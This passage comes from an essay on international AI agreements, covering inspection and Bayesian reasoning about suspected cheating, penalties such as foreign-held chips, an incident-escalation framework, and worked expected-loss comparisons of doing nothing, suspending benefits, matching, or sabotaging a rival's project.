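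Inspection brings better evidence, and even a refusal is informative. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival has cheated. If 90% of cheating states would refuse inspection, and 30% of honest states would do the same to protect other secrets, then a refusal should raise the government's estimate to 82%. That might justify a penalty but would be weak grounds for an attack.

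A government can also match its rival's step by crossing the same line. This takes away the rival's lead without harming anyone directly, but both states then have the more dangerous technology, and neither can unlearn it. If the government was wrong to suspect its rival of crossing the line, it will be the one that broke the agreement.

Suspending benefits is easier to undo. Rivals could pause shared research or access to chips. Patell and Guest describe a way to prepare such a penalty in advance. A country keeps some of its AI chips on foreign territory and uses them remotely, and the host can seize or destroy them if the country breaks its promise. Unlike a mutual return to racing, this hurts the violator more than the injured state. Because responding does the injured state less harm, smaller violations also become worth punishing.

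A violator might take the chips back by force, and nobody knows how many chips would be enough to deter cheating. Patell and Guest designed the arrangement for a country on the verge of overwhelming power, which would be most tempted to forfeit the chips. It may work better on a middle rung, where the gain from cheating is smaller and the violator still needs the chips.

### Deciding which reports matter

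Governments that receive many reports also need rules for deciding which ones need a response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of questions that sort AI incidents into three groups. Some need international coordination, others call for information-sharing or technical help, and the rest need no international response.

The questions cover eight criteria: whether AI helped cause the incident, whether the rules cover it, whether it belongs on a short list of emergencies, whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents, how severe the harm is, how far the harm spreads across borders, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether a near miss exposed a wider weakness. When Gomez and colleagues tried the questions on ten incidents, five called for international coordination, two for a lesser alert and three for no international response.

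An AI ladder could include a short list of events that would trigger a response before anyone had proved harm, such as the theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over one. Health authorities treat smallpox this way, and a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case. Governments could add fully automated AI research to the list.

Asking whether incidents share a cause could help counter salami tactics. In one test case, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. Each image fell below the threshold for international action, but together they passed it. Similarly, ten slightly oversized training runs by one developer might together warrant a response, even if none would alone.

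For ongoing harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate. Rivals could similarly consult whenever the share of research that is automated rose unusually fast, without having to agree on a safe limit such as 30%. They would first need to agree on how to measure that share.

The framework from Gomez and colleagues deals with accidents and misuse, and rivals who suspect each other of cheating would need stricter rules. The researchers discarded a case of military targeting because existing regulations often exclude military AI, the kind rivals would worry about most. They also found that developers usually hold the early evidence and have the least reason to report it. The ten incidents they assessed are too few to show how often the criteria would miss something, and other assessors might have sorted them differently.

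### A crossing suspected with 60% confidence

Suppose two states have agreed to limit the size of training runs, a middle rung of a longer ladder. One sees the other gathering far more chips than it declared. The chips could be for a forbidden training run or for a national cloud service, an innocent explanation from Arnold's essay. Analysts put the chance of a violation at 60%. The table gives invented losses for the state that suspects a violation, including any harm from retaliation.

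| Response | Loss if the rival crossed | Loss if it did not | Expected loss at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Suspend benefits | 20 | 5 | 14 |
| Match the step | 22 | 20 | 21 |
| Sabotage the project | 15 | 60 | 33 |

Sabotage is the best response to a real violation and by far the worst to a false alarm. Compared with doing nothing, it reduces the state's losses by 15 if the suspicion is right and increases them by 60 if it is wrong, so it is better than doing nothing only if the state is more than 80% confident. Suspending benefits reduces losses by 10 or increases them by 5, so it is better than doing nothing above 33%. It remains the best choice until confidence reaches about 92%, when sabotage becomes better. Analysts who disagreed about whether the chance of a violation was 40% or 80% could therefore still agree on suspending benefits.

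The state could wait a month for inspectors. Suppose they detect 80% of real violations but also report a violation in 20% of innocent cases. A positive report would raise the state's confidence that a violation occurred from 60% to 86%, and a clean report would lower it to 27%. If the state suspended benefits only after a positive report, its expected loss would be 13.6 before counting any harm from the delay, barely better than the 14 it expects from suspending them immediately. It would probably do better to suspend benefits at once, send the inspectors, and restore benefits if they found nothing.

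If the two states have no shared benefits to suspend and can't agree to match each other, the suspicious state can only sabotage its rival or do nothing. At 60%, it does nothing. After a positive report, it expects to lose 26 by doing nothing and 21 by sabotage, so it chooses sabotage, even though one positive report in seven is false. If it could suspend benefits instead, it would expect to lose only 18. The mild response is valuable partly because it gives a state with uncertain evidence an option between sabotage and doing nothing.

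The balance between sabotage and doing nothing changes near the top of the ladder. Suppose an unanswered crossing there causes a loss of 300, and sabotage would reduce that to 50. If a mistaken attack still causes a loss of 60, sabotage is the better choice when the state is more than 19% confident that the crossing happened. If the mistake could start a larger war and the loss is 600, the state needs to be 71% confident. The decision then depends less on the evidence of a crossing than on the losses from an unanswered crossing and a mistaken attack, which nobody knows how to estimate.
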